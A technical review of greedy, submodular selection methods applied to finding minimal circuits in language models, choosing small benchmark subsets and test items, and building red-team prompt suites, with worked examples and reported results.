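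Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads and judged it by three criteria:

- A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when it runs by itself.
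- It is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, so that it also reacts like the full model when researchers disable some of its parts.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

A network can't run with components missing, so researchers test faithfulness by patching (also called ablation). They run the model on a prompt and replace the activation, or output value, of each component outside the circuit. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. They compare the result with the full model's output. One common measure is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. Another is the KL divergence between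 the two predicted distributions over the next word, which is zero if they are identical.

### The ACDC loop

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this manual work into an algorithm called ACDC, which became the model for later deletion methods. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

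1. Take the next component and one of the edges that lead into it.
2. Patch that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, and keep all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure the KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run returned nine heads, which were enough to perform the task. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

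ACDC is slow but still in use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used ACDC instead of EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits retained 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size retained 2–15%. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that a related gradient method can miss interactions between components because it uses a linear approximation.

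Unlike the greedy deletion in the first section, ACDC tests the increase in divergence from each removal (step 4), not the total divergence. At τ = 0.0575, the threshold used in the indirect-object run, a hundred removals that each add 0.05 would all pass and together bring the divergence to 5. The threshold therefore doesn't limit how unfaithful the final circuit can be. The minimality proof also doesn't apply, because it requires a fixed condition that a set either meets or fails.

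A single pass can also leave useless edges. Suppose ACDC keeps the edge from component B to the output and later removes every edge into B. B then computes only its corrupted value, so its remaining edge has no effect. In the indirect-object run, Conmy and colleagues therefore removed every edge that wasn't on a path from the input.

### A condition that is monotone by construction

The first section's proof that one deletion pass yields a subset-minimal circuit requires a monotone faithfulness condition. Without one, deletion can get stuck, as it did in that section's exclusive-or network. Hadad and colleagues show that zero patching can cause the same problem in an ordinary neural network. Three hidden units compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x) and x, where ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, so it equals x. The third unit alone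 would be enough, but removing any one unit from the full network changes the output for positive x, so deletion keeps all three no matter how many passes it makes.

Hadad and colleagues then propose a faithfulness condition that they prove is monotone under two assumptions. The condition requires the circuit to stay within a tolerance of the model for every input in a region Z and every patch that comes from running the model on an input in a second region Z′. The first assumption is that Z′ contains Z. The second is that if some components take certain values on one input in Z′, and other components take certain values on another, then a single input in Z′ produces all of those values together.

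1. Suppose circuit C meets the condition, and C′ is C with one more component, c.
2. Run C′ on an input z, and patch everything outside it with values from an input z′. Component c now has its value from z.
3. The output is the same as if C had run on z with a mixed patch, in which c has its value from z and the other outside components have theirs from z′.
4. By the two assumptions, this mixed patch is one that C has already passed. The output of C′ is therefore within the tolerance too.

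Free recombination is a very strong assumption. In a network where every neuron is a component, the first layer's values determine the second layer's. Free recombination would require an input that produces one image's values in the first layer and another image's values in the second. This is impossible unless the second layer has the same values throughout the region. Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on networks with several layers and did not test this assumption, so the theorem doesn't establish that the circuits they found are subset-minimal.

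A stricter test would avoid the problem by giving each component its own interval of values and verifying the circuit against every combination of values from those intervals. If each interval includes every value its component can compute while others are patched, the condition is monotone, because any value that c computes in step 2 is already a permitted patch for C. The resulting circuits would probably be larger.

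### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues look for a cardinally minimal circuit using blocking sets. For a monotone condition, these are the sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. If a faithful circuit included no member of some blocking set, it would lie within the network left after removing that set. Monotonicity would then make that network faithful, so the set would not be blocking. Conversely, any selection that includes a member of every blocking set is faithful, so the smallest such selection is a cardinally minimal circuit.

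Suppose a behaviour needs component E and at least one of A and B. The minimal blocking sets are {E} and {A, B}, and the smallest circuits that include a member of each are {E, A} and {E, B}.

The algorithm removes each component separately, then each pair, then each triple, and records each removal that breaks faithfulness as a blocking set. After each round, it computes the smallest selection that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far. The size of this selection is a lower bound for every faithful circuit, so if the selection is itself faithful, it is cardinally minimal. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, going up to triples took thousands of verification queries per image. Some circuits found by a single deletion pass were as small as the lower bound.

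That comparison also depends on monotonicity. In the exclusive-or network, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the output. The algorithm therefore records five blocking sets with one component each and selects all five components. It finds that they are faithful and returns them as the smallest circuit, although the true smallest circuit is v1 alone.

Computing the smallest selection is NP-complete, although modern solvers can often find it. Hadad and colleagues also describe a very fast binary search from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's (2025) work on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. It puts the components in a fixed order and finds a point at which removing one more turns a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. For the 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes at most 16 tests, compared with 32,923 for one deletion pass and up to 542 million for repeated passes. But the binary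 search guarantees only quasi-minimality, which means that the circuit has at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful.

### Circuits verified across a region

Researchers usually test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared this with formal verification, in which a program proves that the circuit stays within the tolerance for every input in a small region around the sample. They tested both methods on four small vision networks with 8 to 72 components. They used the same deletion pass and zero patching for both, and based each circuit on three images.

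| Data set | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Sampled circuits that held across the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance across the region, because the pass removed a component only after proving that the remaining ones would. They were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with well under a second for a sampled one.

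These percentages measure robustness to small changes in the input, not how often monotonicity fails. A condition tested on three images could be monotone without guaranteeing anything about a fourth. The percentages also depend on the region's width. On MNIST, the share of sampled circuits that held fell from 46% to zero as the radius grew from 0.005 to 0.05.

### Components that lower the score

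Experiments on language models provide evidence against monotonicity. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The full model has 1,377 edges and an average logit difference of 0.48. A circuit with 258 of those edges reached 0.58, or 121% of the full model's score, so restoring the other 1,119 edges lowers the score. The circuit therefore satisfies the condition "a logit difference of at least 0.5", but the full model does not.

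Some components work against the behaviour. The indirect-object circuit includes "negative" heads that reduce the score of the correct name. When ACDC optimized the logit difference, it didn't recover these heads at any threshold, because removing them increases the logit difference. When it used KL divergence instead, it recovered them only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in late MLP layers, which lower the model's score for the most likely next word.

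Measuring how far a circuit's score is from the full model's, instead of the score itself, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a core component contributes 2 to the logit difference, a second component adds 1 and a third subtracts 1. The full model scores 2, and so does the core alone. If the tolerance is 0.5, the core is faithful, but the core and the second component together are not, because they score 3. Greedy deletion starts with all three components. Removing any one of them changes the score by at least 1, so greedy deletion removes nothing and returns the whole network.

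The best patching method also varies between tasks. On the Python task, ACDC with corrupted prompts and τ = 0.067 found a circuit of 98 edges with a logit difference of 0.32. Patching with zeros at the same threshold gave 177 edges and a logit difference of −2.9, so the circuit assigned higher logits to wrong answers than to correct ones. But on two tiny transformers that researchers had built to run a known program, patching with zeros recovered the exact circuit, while patching with corrupted inputs did poorly.

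Hadad and colleagues' vision networks show the same sensitivity. They tested circuits against patches from a whole region of inputs, and only 38–58% of the circuits found with zero patching and 33–63% of those found by patching with averages stayed within the tolerance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this kind of problem. It was released with AutoCircuit, a library that runs ACDC much faster than the original code, which makes it easier to repeat a search with several kinds of patching.

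### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Components can interact strongly even where monotonicity holds. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the edges of a circuit into three kinds of gates. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. In the terms used here, AND gates are supermodular, OR gates are submodular and ADDER gates are modular. The table gives the score of a two-input gate that is worth 1 when both inputs are present.

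| Gate | Score with one input | Loss from removing one of two | Gain from adding the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deletion methods measure the loss from removing an input. They keep both inputs of an AND gate, because removing either one breaks it. At an OR gate, they remove whichever input they test first and keep the other. Greedy selection can miss both inputs of an AND gate, just as it can miss the paired components in the first section.

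Chen, Yang and colleagues compare the usual approach, which starts from a clean run and corrupts edges, with one that starts from a corrupted run and restores them. The first finds complete AND gates but only part of each OR gate, and the second does the opposite. They propose combining the results of both. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuit damaged performance more than removing an ordinary circuit with the same number of edges. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness test would not have revealed the missing OR inputs.

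The missing inputs also make results less repeatable. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds on the indirect-object task. At 1,000 edges, pairs of ordinary ACDC circuits differed by about 22 more edges on average than pairs of combined circuits. In the circuits they examined, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which suggests that the inputs are interchangeable.

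Their claim that any circuit is a combination of these three gates is too strong. All three gates are monotone as long as every input to an ADDER gate contributes positively, and so is any combination of them. Such combinations therefore can't represent the exclusive-or network or a head that lowers the score.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues' circuit contains a natural OR gate. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads take over if the name movers fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

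McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect after finding that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. They were surprised to see it in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), trace some self-repair to simpler causes. LayerNorm, a step that rescales the signals in a transformer, can amplify what remains after a component is removed. Later components also normally erase part of an attention head's output, and have less to erase once the head is gone.

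Removing one component from an intact model measures its marginal gain when everything else is present. For redundant components, this is their smallest marginal gain. The name movers appear to account for 11% of the logit difference (0.28 of 2.57), although they produce much of it in the intact model. A backup that is inactive until it is needed appears to contribute nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component.

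They solved this by measuring the effect of removing each head both in the intact model and after removing the name movers, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked each head by its effect in the intact model alone. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal caused similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups' growth in importance is therefore specific to losing the name movers.

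They also removed the name movers while holding the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The method is less precise elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the user to know the primary components in advance.

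Backups are compatible with both monotonicity and submodularity, so they don't invalidate the proof for greedy deletion, but they do affect which circuit greedy deletion finds. A condition that allows the logit difference to fall by 15% still holds after removing all three name movers. A deletion pass that tests them early could therefore discard them and keep the backups. The resulting circuit would be faithful, and possibly subset-minimal, but it would describe how the model solves the task without its name movers instead of how the intact model does.

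### Faithful circuits that are incomplete

The completeness criterion should catch missing backups. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it and the full model still agree after researchers remove any subset of the circuit's components from both. A circuit that includes only one input of an OR gate fails this test, because removing that input disables the circuit while the full model can still use the other input. But a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only a few of them.

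Gong and colleagues tested one removal, that of the three name movers. They measured how much it changed the logit difference in the circuit and in the full model, and defined the circuit's incompleteness as the gap between the two changes. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.30 for the circuit documented by Wang and colleagues, and 0.24 when Gong and colleagues added the eight heads from their own ranking to the circuit without backups. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal gave 0.18, although these heads matched the known backups less well. A good completeness score for one removal therefore does not prove that the circuit contains the right components.

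Some researchers use a definition that takes less computation to check, by which a circuit is complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. This can conflict with faithfulness when the circuit also has to be small. In an example from Chen, Yang and colleagues, the outputs of an AND gate and an OR gate add up to the result. The smallest faithful circuit contains both AND inputs and one OR input, while the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains one AND input and both OR inputs. A circuit that passes both tests must include all four inputs, so it isn't minimal for either test alone.

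### What one deletion pass supports

After one pass with a fixed faithfulness condition, a paper can claim that the circuit meets the condition for the prompts, patching and tolerance it used. It can also claim that each remaining component was indispensable when the pass tested it. With ACDC's rule, the paper needs to report the final divergence separately, because τ doesn't limit it. Stronger claims need further evidence:

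- **Locally minimal:** a second pass over the circuit that removes nothing. For a circuit of 68 edges, this takes only 68 more tests.
- **Subset-minimal:** a proof that the condition is monotone, or a test of every subset. Twenty components have about a million subsets, so an exhaustive test is feasible only for small circuits and fast conditions.
- **Cardinally minimal:** a proof of monotonicity together with a matching lower bound from blocking sets, or a test of every smaller set in the whole network.
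- **Complete:** a comparison of the circuit and the full model after removing the same components from both, including groups of components, and a search for backups outside the circuit.
- **Unique:** more than repeated runs can prove, but runs with different deletion orders can quickly disprove it.

The result of a single pass can accurately be described as "a faithful circuit of 68 edges under corrupted-prompt patching", but not as "the minimal circuit for this behaviour", even if every edge in the circuit matters.

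## Choosing a small set of benchmarks or test items

Running every benchmark on every new model is expensive, and many of the scores are redundant. For example, scores in college chemistry and high-school chemistry largely rise and fall together. A developer can therefore run a new model on a few benchmarks and estimate its other scores. Greedy selection can choose those benchmarks, with the full set of benchmarks as the ground set and an objective computed from past models' scores.

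Smola measured this redundancy in tables of public scores. For 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, two underlying dimensions (principal components) account for 90% of the variation. For 118 models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards, eight dimensions do. The prediction method has three steps:

1. Standardize each benchmark's scores, so that past models have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
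2. Estimate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks from the past models.
3. Run the new model on the selected benchmarks and predict each of the others by linear regression, with coefficients computed from the correlations.

The measure of success is R², the share of the variance in the unmeasured scores that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as each benchmark's past average, and negative for worse ones.

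### Four objectives from one correlation matrix

The R² for a new model is unknown at the time of selection, so the method needs a surrogate objective. The correlation matrix yields at least four:

- Facility location, as in the first section, adds up every benchmark's correlation with its best selected proxy. Negative correlations count as zero. (The name comes from the problem of opening a few facilities so that every customer is near one.)
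- Explained variance regresses every benchmark on the selected ones and adds up the shares of variance that the regressions explain.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly. For a fixed number of benchmarks, maximizing it amounts to maximizing the logarithm of the determinant of their correlation matrix.
- Mutual information between the selected and the unselected scores is half the logarithm of det(R_A) × det(R_B) / det(R), where R is the full correlation matrix, R_A covers the selected benchmarks and R_B the rest.

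Take three benchmarks. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C is unrelated to both.

| Selected | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.9 | 1.81 | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | −1.66 | 0 |
| A and C | 2.9 | 2.81 | 0 | 0.83 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 | −1.66 | 0 |

Facility location is monotone and submodular for the reasons given in the first section, so greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best value. If benchmarks differ in size, a variant guarantees half of that, about 32%. It picks benchmarks by gain per question, then keeps either that set or the best single benchmark within the question limit, whichever has the higher value. In MMLU, where subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, Smola found that accounting for size matters a great deal when the limit is small.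 With 1% of all the questions, the variant reached an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.37 for a greedy order that ignored size.

**Explained variance** is the objective closest to the goal. If the estimated correlations were exact, a selection of k out of N benchmarks with explained variance F would have an expected R² of (F − k)/(N − k). Explained variance is monotone, because adding benchmarks to a regression never reduces it. But it isn't submodular, so greedy selection has only the weaker guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ).

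**Mutual information** is submodular but not monotone. In the table, adding B to A lowers it from 0.83 to 0, because no benchmarks are left for the pair to predict. Random greedy guarantees 1/e of the optimum on average. Plain greedy selection of k benchmarks guarantees only 63% of the optimum minus kε, where ε is the largest drop that adding one benchmark can cause in sets of up to 2k. With k = 5, kε was at least 16% of the value greedy selection found on MMLU and at least 29% on MTEB, a collection of 56 tasks for text-embedding models.

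Smola's runs also show how easily a user could mistake mutual information for a monotone function. On each of the four main tables, all 750 greedy steps raised mutual information. Yet in every run on MMLU and MTEB, at least one candidate that greedy selection passed over would have lowered it. A curve that rises along the greedy path is no evidence of monotonicity, because greedy selection avoids the items that would make it fall.

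**Entropy** is submodular, but its gains are never positive. Each gain is the logarithm of the share of the new benchmark's variance that the selected ones leave unexplained, and that share is at most 1. The best set of "up to k" benchmarks is therefore the empty one, and a bound requires the arbitrary shift described in the first section. Each benchmark on its own has a value of zero, so the first pick is a tie.

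The first version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when only a few benchmarks were selected. The tie made this comparison misleading, because rounding errors had determined entropy's first benchmark. Smola then broke the tie in favour of the benchmark with the most explained variance, and withdrew the recommendation in the current version because entropy's first pick on MMLU now predicted better than mutual information's (0.860 against 0.832).

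The 63% guarantee for facility location is also weaker than it looks, because each selected benchmark is its own perfect proxy and contributes 1 to the total. Suppose we pick 10 of 20 benchmarks and the best possible value is 20. The guarantee for ten picks is 65%, or 13, and the selected benchmarks contribute 10 of that. The other ten could therefore have an average credit of only 0.3.

### Skill and noise

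The first section's example of reasoning and verbosity showed why explained variance isn't submodular. We can quantify the failure in a version with a single target, a skill. Benchmark X1 measures the skill and some unrelated noise in equal parts, and benchmark X2 measures only that noise. X1 alone explains half the variance of the skill, X2 alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. X2's marginal gain therefore grows from 0 to 0.5 once X1 is in the set. The separate gains sum to half the joint gain, so γ is at most 0.5 and the guarantee is at most 39%.

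The full objective adds up the variance explained in every benchmark, including X1 and X2, so this example doesn't settle whether its returns diminish. If the suite consists of X1, X2 and one benchmark that measures only skill, X2 adds 1.5 when chosen first (1 for itself and 0.5 for X1) but only 1 when X1 has already been chosen, so returns do diminish in this case.

The counterexample in Smola's appendix uses three skill benchmarks instead of one. If the skill accounts for 90% of each skill benchmark's variance and independent noise for the rest, X2 still adds 1.5 to the sum when chosen alone. When chosen after X1, it adds 1.85, which is 0.5 for the half of X2's variance that X1 doesn't explain plus 0.45 for each skill benchmark. X2 adds more after X1 than alone, so the sum isn't submodular either.

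Real scores show the same effect. On the four main tables, 10% to 14% of the candidates' gains grew after a greedy pick. Smola computed γ exactly for two picks and found averages from 0.71 to 0.91, which guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 51% to 60% of the optimum.

### A submodularity claim for the same objective

Wang (2026) claims in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* that a closely related objective is monotone and submodular, and that greedy selection therefore has the 1 − 1/e guarantee. Each benchmark is a vector of length 1, and the dot product of two vectors is the correlation between their benchmarks. The objective is a selection's coverage, which is the share of the total variance that lies in the subspace its vectors span.

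The squared length of a benchmark's projection onto the subspace is the share of its variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks explains. Coverage is the average of these shares, which equals the explained variance divided by the number of benchmarks. Smola's counterexample therefore applies, and with five benchmarks the gain in coverage grows from 0.30 to 0.37.

The proof uses the wrong formula for the marginal gain. Wang gives the gain as ‖r‖² divided by the total variance, where r is the part of the new benchmark's vector that lies outside the current subspace. This quantity shrinks as the set grows, but it measures only the unexplained variance of the new benchmark. The true gain includes the variance that the new direction explains in every benchmark. It is rᵀΣr / ‖r‖², divided by the total variance, where Σ is the correlation matrix written in the same coordinates as the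 vectors.

The gains from Wang's formula can't be the marginal gains of any set function, because their total depends on the order in which we add the benchmarks. In the suite of noise, mixture and pure skill, selecting all three benchmarks covers everything, so the gains must add up to 100% in any order. With Wang's formula, they add up to 67% if we add noise, then skill, then the mixture, and to 50% if we add noise, then the mixture, then skill.

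A second proof in the appendix avoids this formula but relies on the claim that the squared length of any fixed vector's projection is submodular in the selected set. The single-target example refutes that claim, since adding X2 increases the squared length of the skill's projection by 0 when nothing else is selected and by 0.5 when X1 is already selected. Wang attributes the property to Das and Kempe, among others, but Das and Kempe introduced their submodularity ratio because explained variance is not submodular.

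In one passage, Wang instead defines the vectors as the columns of the correlation matrix, but the theorem still fails under this definition. If noise makes up 70% of the mixture and the three skill benchmarks are almost pure, X2's gain in coverage still grows, from about 0.36 to 0.42.

The theorem also gives an upper bound on the number of benchmarks that greedy selection needs. For Wang's suite of 12 benchmarks, which has an effective dimensionality of 4.80, the bound for 90% coverage is five, but greedy selection needed seven in the paper's experiments.

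The experimental results don't depend on the theorem. Greedy selection clearly helped when Wang picked only two benchmarks. The rank correlation between the pair's ranking of models and the full suite's was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for random pairs. With seven of the 12 benchmarks, random subsets did just as well. A user of this method can report these results, and can add a guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) once someone has computed γ for the data.

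### How well the selections predict

Smola compared the objectives with three simple baselines on 11 tables of scores. The baselines were random benchmarks, the benchmarks with the highest average correlation, and a selection based on principal components. For each table, Smola divided the models into ten groups, held out one group at a time, and computed the correlations from the remaining models. Repeating this with five random divisions gave 50 comparisons per table. The table shows the average R² with five benchmarks on the four main score tables.

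| Table | Share of scores available | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress (scores from papers and model cards) | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

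Across 32 combinations of table and number of picks, facility location was never significantly worse than mutual information, entropy or any baseline. It was significantly better than each of them in 15 to 22 combinations. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six combinations, by at most 0.005.

The information objectives fell behind because they can favour benchmarks that predict the others poorly. Entropy favours a benchmark that the selected ones predict badly, and such a benchmark may not predict any others either. Mutual information starts with the benchmark that all the others together predict best, whether or not it predicts them well. On the pooled leaderboards, this was usually the overall score of a chat benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. The other benchmarks explained 95% of its estimated variance, but it predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. MMLU's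 astronomy subject, usually the first benchmark selected under the explained-variance objective, predicted the others with an R² of 0.53.

The guarantees do little to explain these results. Smola searched exhaustively for the best three benchmarks in each main table. Greedy selection averaged at least 98.8% of the best facility-location value, compared with the theorem's guarantee of 70% for three picks. It also averaged at least 97.7% of the best explained variance, which has no fixed guarantee. For mutual information, random greedy has a better guarantee than plain greedy selection, but with five picks it found lower values on all four tables and predicted no better.

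On BenchPress, greedy selection came within 1% of the best facility-location value on average, but no method predicted significantly better than random selection for any number of picks. The table has only 83 models, with two-thirds of their scores missing, so the correlations are unreliable. For the five benchmarks chosen for explained variance, the R² forecast from the formula (F − k)/(N − k) was 0.756, but the actual R² was −0.085. On MMLU, the forecast was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. Smola therefore warns that the guarantees don't cover prediction accuracy.

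A user can make the same comparison with little effort by holding out some past models and checking the forecast against their measured R². The result shows whether the correlations are good enough for the choice of objective to matter.

### New models and new kinds of benchmark

Developers select benchmarks for models that don't exist yet, and predicting scores for those is harder than for random held-out models. Smola therefore also estimated correlations from older models and used them to predict newer models' scores. Five benchmarks chosen by facility location gave the best predictions on two tables and close to the best on a third.

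Part of this success came from a general rise in scores. On data from the research group Epoch AI, split into older and newer models at January 2025, facility location reached an R² of 0.635 on the newer models when measured against the older models' average. Measured against the newer models' own average, its R² fell to −0.963, and no other method got above zero. Its predictions reflected the overall improvement, but they were less accurate than predicting the newer models' average for every new model.

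Models from unfamiliar families were also harder to predict. On MTEB, facility location's R² fell from 0.77 for random held-out models to an average of 0.62 when Smola held out one developer's models at a time, ranging from 0.32 to 0.87 across developers. The selected benchmarks barely changed, so the drop came from differences between the models rather than from a change in the selection.

The selection also covers only the benchmarks included in the objective. Smola removed one group of related benchmarks, chose five from the rest, and used them to predict scores in the removed group. On MTEB and the pooled leaderboards, selections made without data from the removed group predicted its scores no better than random selections did. When the objective included the group's benchmarks as targets but the method could not select them, the R² on MTEB rose from 0.67 to 0.71. A team that chooses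 from a table of coding and mathematics scores therefore has no reason to expect the selected benchmarks to predict results on other kinds of tests, such as deception tests.

### Selecting test items

Benchmarks can also be shortened by keeping only some of their questions. Two influential methods for doing this date from 2024. Anchor Points chooses questions using past models' confidence in their answers. tinyBenchmarks uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

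Both approaches rely on results from past models. Smola cites a 2025 study by Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, which found that random questions combined with a regression did better than most versions of either approach, and that both get worse when new models outperform the old ones. This would be expected if past results hold little information about the new models. If every past model failed a question, their answers can't show which future models will pass it or what else those models will be able to do.

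In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) select test items without using models' past answers. They turn each prompt and its reference answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and use facility location to choose items based on the similarities between embeddings. They tested this on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and the answers of 18 models.

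As long as the similarities aren't negative, the 1 − 1/e guarantee holds, but it is not very informative if almost all prompts resemble each other somewhat, because the first few picks then capture nearly all of the value. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only each prompt's strongest similarities and set similarities between prompts from different benchmarks to zero. Both changes preserve monotonicity and submodularity, but they also define a new objective. Yao and colleagues use the scores of some of the models to tune how many similarities to keep, and the guarantee applies to the resulting objective.

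With 80 prompts chosen by facility location, the estimate of a model's overall score was off by 5.0% on average, compared with 8.4% for random prompts. The error was 14.1% when Yao and colleagues used features learned from the models' answers instead of from text. Eighteen models were too few to learn stable features. For many benchmarks, the similarities between prompts changed considerably depending on which 12 of the 18 models the features came from.

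The worst method in the comparison selected the hardest prompts. Its objective is modular, so greedy selection maximizes it exactly, which is a better guarantee than facility location has. Its estimated scores were still off by about 69%, because a model's results on the hardest prompts don't predict its average well.

Hard examples can still be useful for another purpose. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Nian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) chose examples for OPRO, in which one language model proposes instructions, a second tries them on a fixed set of examples, and the best-scoring instructions are kept. Averaged over two budgets and three mathematics and science tests, instructions found with facility location scored 64.6, below the 66.0 for random examples. Choosing the examples on which the model stated the least confidence, another modular objective,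 gave 67.6. The differences are modest, but here too the ranking of the methods doesn't follow their guarantees.

The guarantee for facility location is also weaker than usual here, because of the added-constant problem described in the first section. Nian and colleagues avoid negative similarities by rescaling the cosine of two embeddings to (1 + cosine)/2, which gives unrelated examples a similarity of 0.5. If the average cosine between examples is 0.3, a typical example by itself scores 65% of the highest conceivable value, so that one example meets the 63% guarantee for any budget.

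### Why rare, severe failures drop out

All these methods aim to reproduce average scores, but an average can hide the rare, dangerous failures that matter most in a safety evaluation. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 test prompts lead a model to give usable instructions for a weapon. A subset without those two prompts would give an estimated failure rate of zero, which is within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate but misses every dangerous answer. A random subset of 100 prompts has only a 19% chance of including at least one of those two prompts.

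Facility location can be even less likely to include dangerous prompts. Suppose the other prompts form groups of 100, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0 between groups. The first prompt chosen from a group adds 1 for itself and 0.8 for each of the other 99, for a total of 80.2. A dangerous prompt that resembles no other adds only 1, so greedy selection takes one prompt from every group before any of the dangerous ones. If similarities vary within a group, even a second prompt from the same group can come before them, because raising the similarity of 40 prompts by 0.05 adds about 2. The objective gives every prompt equal weight, regardless of severity.

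Averages also hide errors that cancel out. If a subset overestimates a model's coding by ten points and underestimates its mathematics by ten, the overall score looks right. Yao and colleagues therefore report errors for five capabilities separately. With 80 prompts, facility location's error averaged 14.1% across the separate capabilities, nearly three times its error for the overall score. The score for a single capability is also an average, so it can hide a rare failure in the same way.

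Scores for whole benchmarks have another limitation. If no past model showed a particular failure, its column in the score table is constant and correlates with nothing, so a correlation-based objective can't be used to find a proxy for it, however good the approximation.

Two remedies preserve the guarantee. Smola points out that a selection can start from a set of mandatory benchmarks, because facility location's gains over that set remain monotone and submodular. The guarantee then covers the choice of the others. A user can also multiply each item's credit by a weight, as Nian and colleagues do for difficult examples, and any non-negative weights keep both properties. In the example above, a dangerous prompt with a weight of 100 would come before any group of ordinary ones. But someone must first know which prompts are dangerous, and neither remedy helps with a failure that the test collection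 doesn't contain.

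## Choosing red-team prompts for coverage

A red-team suite is meant to expose as many different problems as possible, rather than to reproduce an average as a benchmark subset does. The ground set is a pool of candidate prompts that people or models have already written, and the task is to choose k of them. The objective that best fits this purpose is the number of distinct types of failure, such as leaking private data or giving dangerous medical advice, that the chosen prompts reveal.

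Suppose each prompt reveals a fixed, known set of failure types. The value of a suite is then the number of distinct types its prompts reveal. Like the failure count in the first section, this value is monotone and submodular, because a new prompt adds only the types the suite doesn't already reveal, and adding other prompts first never increases that number. An empty suite has value zero, so the 63% theorem applies in full.

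### Success rates and diversity scores

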